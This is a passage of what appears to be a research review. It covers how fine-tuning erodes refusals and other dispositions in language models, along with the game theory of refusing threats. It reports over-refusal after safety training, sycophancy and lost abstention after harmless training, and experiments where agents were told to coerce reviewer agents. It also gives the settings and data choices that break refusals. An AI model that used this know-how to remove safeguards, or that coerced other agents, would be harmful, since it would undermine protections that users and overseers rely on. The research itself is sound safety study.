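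The choice of data can matter more than any of these settings. The same Llama model gave no unsafe replies after training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, a collection of detailed explanations, and 0.2 per cent of its replies were unsafe after training on 50,000. It also scored higher on MT-Bench than the version trained on Dolly. Since the replies in ORCA also do what the user asks, neither training on compliant replies nor changing the weights can be enough by itself to break refusals.

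The settings account helps explain the collapse that Guo and colleagues reported. Guo's group used a learning rate of 0.00005, and Kim and colleagues found that at this rate harmful compliance rose early and stayed high however long training lasted. Lowering the rate to 0.00002 cut harmful compliance from 15.6 to 8.6 per cent and left the model about as useful. But a developer can find safe settings only by measuring refusals during tuning, and would have to measure any other disposition worth keeping in the same way.

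### LoRA and sharpness-aware training

Guo and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA and with adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation, or ASAM. ASAM still trains all the weights, but it computes each update at slightly changed weights, chosen to make the new task's loss worse. This favours solutions where small changes to the weights affect the loss fairly little. The table shows harmful compliance after training on Alpaca.

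| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ASAM | 6.2% | 63.3% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ASAM | 7.3% | 32.7% | 60.3% |

After 100 examples, LoRA left both models slightly safer than before, whereas full fine-tuning removed most of their refusals. By 5,000 examples, Llama had largely lost this protection, though Qwen had mostly kept it. ASAM at first helped Qwen considerably and Llama only a little. After 5,000 examples, it was no better than full fine-tuning for Qwen and barely better for Llama.

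The researchers explain the pattern by drift that accumulates until it overwhelms the narrow refusal step. The number of updates accounts for some of the pattern. With batches of 32 and five passes through the data, LoRA made about 20 updates on 100 examples and nearly 800 on 5,000. The short run may have been safe mainly because it involved so little training. A weak but steady push would produce the later rise in Llama, although two runs per condition are too few to rule out chance.

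The long LoRA run also gives the clearest evidence that a model can lose its refusals and keep its other abilities. Llama's accuracy on MMLU, the broad exam from section 2, fell only from 68.6 to 65.3 per cent, and its reading score rose slightly. General damage can therefore hardly explain the rise of nearly 40 points in its compliance with harmful requests.

ASAM's weak results are less surprising given that it seeks weights around which the loss on the new task is flat, and nothing in the method also flattens the refusal margin. It therefore leaves H in the formula above uncontrolled. Guo and colleagues also used smaller batches for ASAM than for full fine-tuning, which doubled the number of updates, so their comparison may understate ASAM's benefit.

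A perfect refusal score before fine-tuning also did not guarantee that a model would keep refusing after LoRA fine-tuning. After 100 Alpaca examples, the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples complied with 24.5 per cent of harmful requests, ten times the rate of the version without the extra safety examples.

### Supervised and reinforcement learning

The difference between supervised and reinforcement learning described in section 2 extends to behaviour in general. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, exam questions or arithmetic puzzles, then measured accuracy on other tasks, including a maths test and two safety sets. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy on these other tasks fell by 28 to 39 percentage points after supervised training. After reinforcement learning, it fell by 3.4 points for one training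 task and rose slightly for the other two. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 6 to 29 points under supervised training and almost nothing under reinforcement learning.

They report only averages over the untouched tasks, so the results for refusals can't be separated from the rest. General damage probably contributed a lot. In a separate conversation test, judges preferred the original Llama model's answers to GPT-4's 42 per cent of the time, and this fell to zero after supervised training on the puzzles.

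Reinforcement learning differs from supervised training in several ways, and the researchers tested which one explains why it causes less forgetting. Removing the penalty for moving away from the original model usually made little difference. A simpler algorithm, without the usual adjustment for how good each answer is relative to the others, caused nearly as little forgetting. The remaining difference was the source of the answers. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on text it has just written, which researchers call on-policy data. Shenfeld and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a different comparison. Training on a model's own correct answers protected old skills even without a penalty for wrong answers, whereas penalising wrong answers taken from another model did not protect them.

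The answers also need to be renewed during training. Chen, Razin and colleagues had a Llama model with one billion weights write its answers once, before training, and then trained it on the correct ones. It lost between 7 and 35 points on other tasks. Having the model write new answers before each pass greatly reduced forgetting in the Qwen models they tried this on. These results qualify the control experiment by Fraser and colleagues in section 2, in which training on answers written beforehand did little harm to a Llama model of the same size. Fraser and colleagues used LoRA, which may have kept the model closer to the text it had written. Chen, Razin and colleagues also found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but left the model worse at the new task, even after more passes. Gentle settings can therefore have more of a downside than the results of Kim and colleagues suggest.

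The two groups disagree about how well KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues treat the relationship as close to a law, but Chen, Razin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52. When they trained the small Llama model on exam questions, the supervised run with the smaller divergence led to more forgetting. They also showed in a simulation that reinforcement learning starts to cause forgetting when the new task is far from anything the model already does.

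Cho and colleagues come closest to the test of average shifts proposed above, though they used harmfulness scores instead of margins. After reinforcement learning, the average change on a scale from 0 to 4 was −0.02 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.01). Across the trained models and five sets of requests, the average score rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 18. Several of the models had started with scores well above 0, so their scores had room to fall as well as rise. This looks like undirected drift, except in the largest model, where the score rose on four of the five sets, which may indicate a slight push. After supervised training, the average change was 0.83 and the score rose in all ten comparisons, which is a consistent direction, subject to the caveat in section 2 about the training data.

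On-policy training reduces both drift and pressure, because answers the model already favours require smaller changes. It offers much less protection when the reward directly affects the behaviour. The same problem occurs in the opposite direction when safety training makes models refuse too much. *PolicyAlign* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 94.4 per cent of harmless but suspicious-looking requests before safety training. Supervised safety training lowered this to 81.6 per cent. AlphaAlign, which *EOPSA* (2026) classes as a reinforcement-learning method, lowered it almost as much, to 84.0 per cent. *PolicyAlign*'s own method, in which the model learns from its own answers written with the safety policy in view, lowered it to 88.8 per cent.

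## Refusing to concede to threats

An agent that refuses to concede to threats can end up worse off each time it refuses, since paying a small sum to avoid a large loss is a good deal when considered in isolation. The case for refusing is that some threats are never made because the people who would make them expect a refusal. This also makes the disposition hard to observe, because when it works best there are no threats to refuse.

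### When a threat pays

Suppose a threatener demands 300 from a target and threatens to cause it 1,000 in damage if it refuses. The threatener would lose 100 by carrying out the threat and gain nothing from it. If the target is certain that the threatener will follow through, it loses 700 less by paying.

Now take the threatener's side. Let p be the probability that the target pays, and suppose that the threatener always follows through after a refusal. Its expected gain from making the threat is

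300p − 100(1 − p) = 400p − 100

which is positive only if p is above 0.25. A target that pays less than a quarter of the time is not worth threatening, even though paying would be cheaper for it whenever a threat did arrive. More generally, if the demand is d and following through costs c, the threshold is c/(d + c). Cheap threats are therefore harder to deter. If the damage cost the threatener only 10, threatening would pay against any target that gives in more than about 3 per cent of the time.

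The assumption that the threatener always follows through is a strong one. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a lecture from 1959, analyses a game in which the target resists or complies and the threatener then accepts the answer or punishes. Ellsberg pointed out that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out harms the threatener. Once the target in the example has refused, the threatener would only lose another 100 by following through. A target that expects the threatener to see this will refuse, which makes the threat pointless. Threateners can get around the problem by binding themselves irrevocably to punish, by staking something they would forfeit if they didn't, by leaving the target unsure what would be rational, or by being or seeming irrational.

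Suppose instead that the threatener follows through with probability q, and that the target knows this. The target then loses 1,000q on average by refusing, and the threatener gains on average by threatening if 300p is greater than 100q(1 − p).

| Chance of following through | Average cost of refusing | Threatening pays if the target concedes more often than |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 25% |
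| 50% | 500 | 14% |
| 30% | 300 | 9% |
| 10% | 100 | 3% |

A threatener that often bluffs risks less, so it can profit from targets that rarely concede. But bluffing also reduces the expected damage from refusing. Refusing is a sacrifice only when the threat is credible, and if the chance of damage is below 30 per cent, the target does better to refuse even when it considers that threat alone.

The target's refusal must be credible too, because p in the threatener's calculation is its estimate of what the target will do. A target that always refuses will still be threatened and suffer the damage if the threatener wrongly expects it to concede. One that would always concede but has a reputation for refusing will be safe until somebody tests it.

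### Choosing case by case or choosing a policy

An agent can decide how to respond to the threat in front of it, or which policy to have towards threats in general. An agent following causal decision theory does the first. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory as requiring an agent to ignore any correlation between its own choice and another agent's unless its choice causes the other's. Refusing now can't change the fact that the threat was made, so the agent compares 300 with 1,000 and pays.

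Someone choosing between a policy of paying and a policy of refusing compares the total cost of the threats each would attract. If a target known to pay would receive n threats a year and a target known to refuse would receive m, the yearly costs are 300n and 1,000m. Refusing is the better policy if m is less than 0.3n, that is, if it prevents more than 70 per cent of the threats a payer would receive. For example, if a payer would receive ten threats a year and a refuser one, paying costs 3,000 and refusing costs 1,000.

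The two approaches often give the same advice. A causal reasoner that can commit in advance to refusing has good reason to do so, because the commitment causes threateners to stay away. Even without a binding commitment, it can have reason to refuse if others are watching. Refusing the first threat loses 700 more than conceding, which is worth it if the example discourages at least three later demands of 300. *Factors of extortion scenarios* likewise distinguishes a one-shot encounter from real cases in which the players' choices send signals to others.

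Reputation is a less secure reason to refuse threats than it looks. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* considers a chain store that faces possible competitors in 20 markets and might fight the first to deter the next 19. The store gains nothing by fighting in the last market, because there is nobody left to deter. Competitors can foresee this, so fighting in the nineteenth market doesn't deter anyone either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier market. Game theorists call this the chain-store paradox, since it seems sensible for a real firm to fight early on.

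The two approaches differ when the threat has already arrived, nothing binds the target, and nobody else will learn of its answer. Functional decision theory, which Kundu and colleagues credit to Yudkowsky and Soares, still favours refusing if the threatener could predict the answer. It treats the choice as the output of a decision procedure and selects the output with the best results wherever that procedure matters, including in the threatener's prediction. A procedure that refuses would have given the threatener no reason to make the threat.

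Evidential decision theory, which does count correlations as reasons, gives less support for refusing. Before any threat arrives, being an agent that refuses is evidence that threats will be rare. After a threat arrives, refusing is no longer evidence that it won't, so an evidential reasoner that takes the threat as given also concedes.

Current language models differ in which of these ways they reason, at least about cooperation. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each model was told how similar the other player was to it. Six models never cooperated at 0 per cent similarity and always did at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, and tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it had no control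 over. The experiment contained no threats, and a model that cooperates with its near-copies could still pay an extortionist, for the reason just given.

### Objections to never conceding

A policy of refusing every threat can cost the target more than paying would if it deters too few threateners. Suppose it cuts threats from ten to five, perhaps because some threateners never learn of the policy or don't believe it. The target then loses 5,000 a year, whereas paying would have cost 3,000. A developer who installs such a policy in an AI agent is also risking the user's money.

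If it makes sense for a target to commit to refusing every threat, it makes similar sense for a threatener to commit to threatening and following through, whatever the target's policy. When two such agents meet, the target loses 1,000 and the threatener loses 100 every time. Each would like to commit before the other does and have the other notice, but the argument for refusing gives no reason to think the target will manage this first.

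The policy also depends on telling threats from ordinary bargaining. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. In its example, a payment of 300 leaves the target 700 better off than if the threatener did the damage, and the threatener 400 better off. A supplier who will stop deliveries unless a customer pays more is in a similar position, yet a customer who refused all such terms could hardly do business. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a threat as an announcement of a harmful action that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in taking. This test is reasonable, but applying it requires judging motives, which the other side can disguise.

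This shows that threat refusal is worth preserving only in some settings, and that an agent that occasionally concedes has not necessarily malfunctioned. It does not show that conceding is better in general, because the 70 per cent condition could easily hold for an agent whose policy is public and whose threateners calculate carefully.

### A refusal that deters is never exercised

If everyone knows that a target won't concede to threats, and potential threateners take this into account, no one threatens it. The target's disposition then has no visible effect on its behavior.

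If threateners face a large population of targets like the one in the example, and know what share would pay but not which targets would, threatening is unprofitable as long as at least 75 per cent would refuse. A population in which 80 per cent would refuse therefore looks the same as one in which everyone would, and the share can change between those figures without anyone noticing.

Once the refusal rate falls below 75 per cent, making threats becomes profitable. Targets that refuse now lose 1,000, while those that pay lose 300. If targets learn from these results, more of them will start paying, which makes threats more profitable still. Refusal can therefore weaken slowly and unnoticed while it is not being exercised, then collapse suddenly.

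Game theorists have studied this situation in general terms. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, and a strategy includes planned responses to moves that the other players never make. In *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection*, Binmore and Samuelson (1996) study connected sets of equilibria that specify the same observed behaviour but different responses to moves nobody makes. Learning stops at any point in such a set, so small disturbances can carry the players along it. In the published version, Binmore and Samuelson (1999) conclude that a model of learning should include this drift because it can determine whether the set is stable. They also give a condition under which drift creates strongly stable resting points near the set.

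### When drift keeps refusals alive

Drift can sustain a refusal instead of wearing it away, as Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) found for the ultimatum game in *Learning To Be Imperfect*. The game resembles a threat in that refusing leaves the refuser worse off in the single case. A proposer offers part of a sum of money to a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. The standard prediction is that responders accept any positive amount and proposers therefore offer almost nothing. In the first experiment on the game, however, the most common offer was half.

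Gale and colleagues simulated large populations of proposers and responders who divide 40 units and learn by trial and error. Each responder has a minimum acceptable offer j. If yⱼ is the share of responders with that minimum, it changes over time according to

dyⱼ/dt = (1 − δ) yⱼ (πⱼ − π̄) + δ (ψⱼ − yⱼ)

The first term is the pressure from experience, which makes a strategy spread if its average payoff πⱼ is above the average π̄ for all responders. The second term is drift. A small fraction δ of responders mistake the game for another one, and ψⱼ is the share of these responders who end up with minimum j. In the main simulations, these responders were equally likely to end up with any of the 40 minimums. A similar equation governs the proposers, with its own level of noise.

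Refusing an offer of 4 lowers a responder's payoff only when a proposer makes that offer, so the pressure against refusing shrinks as low offers become rare. The drift doesn't shrink. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that responders either accept or refuse an offer of 4, that 30 per cent currently refuse, that δ is 0.01 and that half of the mistaken responders refuse. If a tenth of proposers offer 4, experience lowers the share of refusers at a rate of about 0.083 and drift raises it at a rate of 0.002. If only one proposer in 10,000 offers 4, experience lowers the share at a rate of about 0.00008 while drift still raises it at 0.002, so the share of refusers grows.

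The table shows the most common offer, out of 40, at which the full simulations settled. All strategies were equally common at the start.

| Noise among proposers | Responders' noise 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.0001 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

The standard prediction is an offer of 1. This outcome appears when proposers are much noisier than responders, because the noise keeps producing low offers and responders learn to accept them. When responders are at least as noisy as proposers, offers settle at 7 or 9. Where nearly all proposers offer 9, many responders would accept less, but enough would refuse that proposers would earn less on average by lowering their offers. Since almost nobody makes a lower offer, the difference between the two groups of responders stays hidden.

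Gale and colleagues also explain why responders might be noisier. If agents take less care when mistakes matter less, they will take little care over how they answer offers they rarely receive. The same reasoning would apply to threats they rarely receive.

Drift protects refusals in this model because many of the mistaken responders refuse low offers. If they all accepted everything, drift would push in the same direction as experience, and refusals would disappear faster. A later paper, *A Behavioral Foundation for Models of Evolutionary Drift*, also supports the view that the effect depends on the form of drift. It derives different models of drift from different assumptions about how agents judge their own play, and shows when each one stabilises equilibria of this kind in the ultimatum and chain-store games.

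The comparison with a fine-tuned language model is loose. In the simulation, drift pulls the population back towards a fixed mix of strategies, whereas undirected drift in a model's weights (section 5) has no fixed mix to return to. The responders also learn from low offers when they arrive, while a model training on recipes and algebra has no threats to learn from. In both cases, though, how well a response works no longer determines what happens to it once it goes unexercised, so one has to ask what other influences are acting on it.

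### How language models answer threats

Few studies have measured how models respond to threats, and the earliest measurements come with a large qualification. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, filtered and corrected them by hand, and sampled 20 answers to each threat to estimate how often a model would concede. One problem in preliminary trials was that some models seemed unwilling ever to give in, which led the researchers to use the longer prompt mentioned in section 1. They say it is unclear whether never giving in is a reasonable strategy.

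Models also often gave in to pointless threats. Each scenario had a version in which the threatener threatened something irrelevant, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas unless the target suspended its advertising campaign. Even strong models often conceded to these as readily as to real threats. The researchers suspect that this comes from pretraining, since in ordinary text a person who threatens to bake very salty bread probably has some reason to think the other person minds. They added instructions not to give in to such threats.

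The concession rates in the main experiment therefore come from models given a prompt written to produce variety, and are weak evidence of what the same models would do without it. The preliminary trials are more revealing, because a model that pays to stop someone baking pizzas can't be weighing 300 against 1,000, or comparing costs at all. It may be responding only to the form of a demand, in which case its answers to real threats don't reflect a considered policy either.

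*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for more recent models. In three of its test settings, one AI agent needs another to approve a data-protection proposal, a piece of code or a research report. Every submission has a flaw that justifies rejection. In some runs, the researchers instructed the first agent to use coercion, and it could harm the reviewer or a named person. Three models served as reviewers.

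When reviewers rejected a submission after a threat, they usually mentioned the pressure and set it aside. The table covers 5,693 such rejections.

| Reviewer | Names the coercion | Says it has no bearing on the decision | Says giving in would itself be a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78% | 76% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60% | 53% | 0% |

Another 943 conversations with a threat ended in approval, or about 14 per cent. Without any attempt at influence, reviewers approved about 8 per cent of submissions. Averaging the published results for the three opponents that threatened in nearly every conversation (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6) gives the following changes in each reviewer's approval rate, in percentage points:

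| Reviewer | Data protection | Code | Research report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7 | +1 | +5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | +32 | −5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0 | +21 | +7 |

Threats barely changed Sonnet's decisions on code, where the other two reviewers often conceded, and Sonnet approved fewer data-protection proposals when threatened than when not. No reviewer resisted threats equally in every setting, so a single concession rate for a model would mean little.

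The threats probably did not cause the rises. Nearly all approvals after a threat came either at the reviewer's first reply or after the other agent had also argued its case. Approval messages mentioned the threats in 71 sentences, none of which gave them as a reason for approving. Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never made threats in these settings, won approval as often as Kimi K2.6, which made them in 98 per cent of its conversations. Runs with coercion also continued after a rejection, which gave the reviewer more chances to approve, while the comparison runs ended at its first decision. By the first reply, approvals had risen by only 0.7 points.

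Smith and colleagues do not rule out another interpretation, which draws on research into coercion by Thomas Schelling and others. A reviewer might concede because of the threat and use the arguments to save face. We can't tell from its messages whether this happened, since a reviewer that wanted to save face would not mention the threat.

The reviewers' firmness is also weak evidence that they are disposed to refuse threats. They had a written policy to apply, and under the one for code review, business pressure was explicitly irrelevant to how serious a flaw is. A model can reject a bad submission by following its instructions, without any general tendency to refuse threats. The remark that giving in would itself be a failure is stronger evidence of such a tendency, but only Sonnet made it with any frequency.

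In a fourth setting, two agents of equal standing negotiated a meeting time, with no rules to determine who was right. The agent applying pressure scored 1 for its preferred time, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a bad time or no meeting. The average score of six opponents told to use coercion fell by 0.35 against Sonnet and rose by about 0.3 against Gemma and 0.2 against GPT-5.4 mini. Against Sonnet, both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 went from getting an acceptable time in every run to scoring 0 in every run. Kimi K2.6 gained 0.495 against Gemma, nearly the full 0.5 between an acceptable time and its preferred one.

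Sonnet seems to be a firm negotiator in general, not only when threatened. It ended up without a meeting when it could have conceded one, which looks like threat refusal, but opponents told to persuade rather than coerce also mostly did worse against it. Sonnet tended to offer them a compromise, which they turned down. Gemma's concessions may be due more to the other side's persistence than to its threats. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.40 against Gemma when told to coerce, although it expressed a threat in only 17 of its 2,221 coercion runs across all settings. The coercion runs were also limited to 8 messages instead of 12, so some might have reached agreement with more time.

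### Surrogate goals

Never conceding protects a target only if it deters threats. A surrogate goal is meant to limit the damage from threats that deterrence doesn't stop. The agent's principal (the person or firm it acts for) gives it an extra goal that is harmless if thwarted, so that threateners can target that goal instead. Oesterheld and colleagues use the goal of preventing other people from burning their own money. A rival who might have threatened to spend $100 on hostile advertising can instead threaten to burn $100, and the agent is equally likely to give in to either threat.

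In the earlier example, suppose the target concedes half the time and the threatener always follows through. The threatener gains 100 on average whether it threatens to do damage or to burn 100 of its own money. With the real threat, the principal loses 650 on average, which is half of 300 plus half of 1,000. With the surrogate threat, it loses only 150 on average, because it loses nothing when the target refuses.

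The threatener has no reason to resist a surrogate goal, because it is no worse off, whereas a policy of never conceding deprives it of its gains. The principal also does not have to work out how strong its bargaining position is. But the threatener has to believe that the agent cares about burnt money, and it has no reason to threaten to burn money rather than do real harm, since both threats work equally well. The principal could make the agent less willing to concede to real threats, but that exposes the principal to more damage from a threatener that overlooks the surrogate goal.

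The agent must also respond to surrogate threats as it would to real ones. If it gave in only to real threats, nobody would have a reason to make surrogate ones. Oesterheld and colleagues measured how closely a model's answers to surrogate threats matched its original answers to real ones. They tested three methods: a prompt that explained the idea, fine-tuning, and a three-step procedure in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the corresponding real threat, and answers that in a fresh conversation. Fine-tuning gave the closest match, followed by the three-step procedure, and the prompt did much worse.

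In April 2024, they fine-tuned only GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 69 of the scenarios for training and the other 32 for testing. The training answers included the model's reasoning, because training on decisions alone had worked poorly. Training on GPT-3.5's own answers worked better than training on answers from the stronger GPT-4, which is consistent with the on-policy findings in section 5.

Fine-tuning had little or no effect on benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Its main side effect appeared in 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. An agent with the surrogate goal should behave in these situations as it did before. For example, it should not start campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. On a rough average, fine-tuning changed the models' probability of intervening by about 9 percentage points. The prompt alone changed it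 by a little over 5 points if the models could reason before answering and by more than 10 if they could not. The three-step procedure changed it by only 1 to 5 points, because a model that detects no surrogate threat answers the original question as usual.

The fine-tuned models also had the explanatory prompt during this test, so the 9 points are not purely an effect of training. Still, they suggest that training on threats can affect behavior in situations that share only their subject with the training data.

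The fine-tuned models' answers to real threats hardly changed, but the researchers had included real threats in the training data to keep those answers steady. They paired the threats with answers chosen to match the model's original rate of conceding. This was rehearsal in the sense of section 3. It shows that a developer who has threat scenarios can preserve a model's responses to them while changing something closely related.

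## Other dispositions under unrelated training

A fair test of whether refusals are unusually fragile would compare them with another disposition that the fine-tuning data do not exercise (section 1). The experiments in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) allow such a comparison, although the study is mainly about harmful training data.

### Refusal and self-interest after the same training

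Kaplan fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B with LoRA on correct answers to 6,000 medical questions. Kaplan then gave the original and fine-tuned models 35 harmful requests and 180 questions about whether they would take more resources, access or autonomy than a task needs. Declining was the right answer in both sets. Qwen can reason step by step before answering, so Kaplan tested it with reasoning on and off. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

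| Behaviour | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | −9 | −31 | −19 |
| Declining extra resources or powers | +1 | +5 | −2 |

The medical data exercised neither refusing requests nor declining extra power, but only refusals fell clearly. This suggests that refusals are a special case, because a general push towards agreement should also have made the model less likely to decline extra power, which is another way of saying no.

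The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Kaplan had not planned the comparison of refusals, and a test with 35 requests can reliably detect only drops of about 20 points or more. For Llama, the questions about self-interest could have missed a change of up to about 10 points. A second scorer, which graded replies from 1 to 7, graded Llama's answers to those questions 0.42 lower on average after training. It also graded Llama's replies to harmful requests slightly higher than before, so the lost refusals may not have led to more dangerous text.

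A larger experiment also found little change after harmless training. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, trained four chat models on 1,000 questions about extreme sports, paired with either dangerous or harmless answers. They then asked the models unrelated questions and had GPT-4o judge the replies, excluding refusals. Replies counted as misaligned if they conflicted badly with human values. This was true of 7.4 to 26.4 per cent of replies after training on dangerous answers, and at most 0.46 per cent after training on harmless ones.

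The models' internal states changed much more than their behaviour. Nghiem and colleagues measured movement along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty and power-seeking. Harmless training caused 72 per cent as much movement as dangerous training in Llama, and 65 per cent as much in Qwen. Kaplan likewise found that training on correct medical advice shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading about twice as much as the additional shift from harmful advice. Either these dispositions can withstand this much drift with little change in behaviour, or the readings also respond to harmless changes, such as changes in writing style. Kaplan favours the second explanation.

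### Admitting ignorance

Saying "I don't know" resembles refusing, because in both cases the model doesn't give the user an answer. Harmless training can damage this behaviour too. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions with answers. During training, the model became substantially worse at indicating in its replies which questions were unanswerable.

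The researchers argue that, after fine-tuning, the model still represented which questions it couldn't answer. A probe trained on the original model's internal states to separate answerable from unanswerable questions also worked on the fine-tuned model, and 60 updates on examples of admitting ignorance restored much of that behaviour. Section 4 described similar evidence for refusals, and the same weakness applies here, since quick relearning does not prove that the original training survived.

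Rehearsal, which mixed examples of admitting ignorance into the HotpotQA training, worked badly. Without it, the fine-tuned model said "I don't know" to unanswerable questions more often than to answerable ones, by an average of 31 percentage points across five tests. With it, the difference shrank to 6 points. On three of the tests, the rehearsed model scored about 67 on a measure that combines precision and recall, which is what a model would score by calling every question unanswerable if half of the questions were unanswerable. Rehearsal seems to have taught the model to say "I don't know" with little regard to whether it could answer the question.

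One likely cause of the original damage is that the training data always supply an answer. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) explains that fine-tuning on facts that were rare or absent in pretraining forces a model to produce answers it hasn't learned. The model then also tends to answer questions that have no answer. Training that always supplies an answer is a form of compliance pressure, so the damage is weak evidence of undirected drift.

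Reinforcement learning can have the same effect, although it does little damage to refusals of harmful requests (section 2). In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models on solvable competition maths problems. They also trained versions of the models with 10 per cent of the data replaced by unanswerable problems, and rewarded them for answering "I don't know" to those. The table shows how often the two chat models declined to answer unanswerable questions.

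| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, solvable only | Qwen2.5-7B, mixed | Llama-3.1-8B, solvable only | Llama-3.1-8B, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 8% | 85% | 0% | 79% |
| Factual questions | 9% | 99% | 1% | 70% |
| Altered competition problems | 2% | 90% | 0% | 75% |

Training on solvable problems alone lowered these rates in all four models, in some cases by more than 80 per cent. The mixed data largely restored the behaviour in the two chat models, and accuracy on solvable maths fell by at most 7 percentage points. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, the mixed data barely helped on maths.

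The formula for reinforcement learning in section 2 explains why this training affects refusal and abstention differently. Refusing a harmful request and complying with it both earn nothing. On a solvable problem, "I don't know" also earns nothing, but an attempt sometimes earns the reward. As an invented example, suppose a model abstains 20 per cent of the time, answers correctly 40 per cent and wrongly 40 per cent, and β is 0.1. The best policy under the formula would abstain only about 0.002 per cent of the time. Training on maths therefore discourages abstaining, and because the weights are shared, the change spreads to questions where abstaining is correct.

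### Tone, accuracy and agreement with users

Training a model to sound warmer can also make it less truthful, even when every answer in the data keeps its original content. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, from an eight-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, and tested the models on facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

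The warm models' error rates averaged 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11 points when users stated a false belief and 12.1 when they also expressed an emotion. Researchers use the term sycophancy for agreeing with users at the expense of truth. Scores on general knowledge and maths held up except in the small Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Refusals of the blunt requests in AdvBench also stayed about the same. Kaplan found the opposite, with refusals falling while another disposition held, so refusals aren't always the first disposition to weaken.

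A control experiment makes it unlikely that fine-tuning alone caused the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The changes in these models' error rates ranged from a rise of 3 percentage points to a fall of 13. If fine-tuning caused errors regardless of style, the warm and cold versions should have been affected similarly. Warmth itself seems to have reduced accuracy, perhaps because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other.

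Other evidence on sycophancy is less detailed. Kaplan notes that Nghiem and colleagues also found weaker resistance to sycophancy after long fine-tuning on harmless instruction data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that neutral data can transfer the tendency to agree with users. Contrastive training teaches a model to favour one reply over another, so the model may learn something from the choice between two harmless replies that it would not learn from either reply alone.

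### Attitudes to risk and stated values

The clearest result on risk comes from *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024), which fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a pretrained model, on data about being harmless, helpful and honest. Before fine-tuning, most of the model's answers about its attitude to risk were neutral. Afterwards, 98 per cent were risk-averse. The model also put less money into a risky asset, and telling it to be risk-loving did not easily undo the change.

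This training had an effect well beyond its subject, since caution in ethics differs from caution with money. But a model that learns to avoid harm may well treat a possible financial loss as a harm. The experiment also did not start from a finished chat model. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) calls the effect of post-training on risk attitudes underexplored.

No known study compares a chat model's stated values before and after unrelated fine-tuning. Kaplan cites Naser, who traced changes in moral values across successive editions of 14 models. These editions differ in their pretraining, safety training and much else, so the changes can't be attributed to unrelated training.

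### What an answer implies about its author

Some of these distant effects make sense if training changes the model's picture of a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, and the Assistant becomes more like that character.

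Bayes' rule expresses the idea more exactly. Let x be a prompt, y the training answer, and c₁ and c₂ two possible characters. The odds of c₁ against c₂ change as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(y | x, c₁) / P(y | x, c₂)

Suppose a malicious character starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 against a conscientious one, and each piece of insecure code in the training data is three times as likely to come from the malicious one. After ten independent examples, the odds are 3¹⁰ to 1,000, or about 59 to 1 in favor of the malicious character. Its other habits become more likely too, even though no example involved them. This calculation shows how modest evidence can add up, though training does not literally carry it out.

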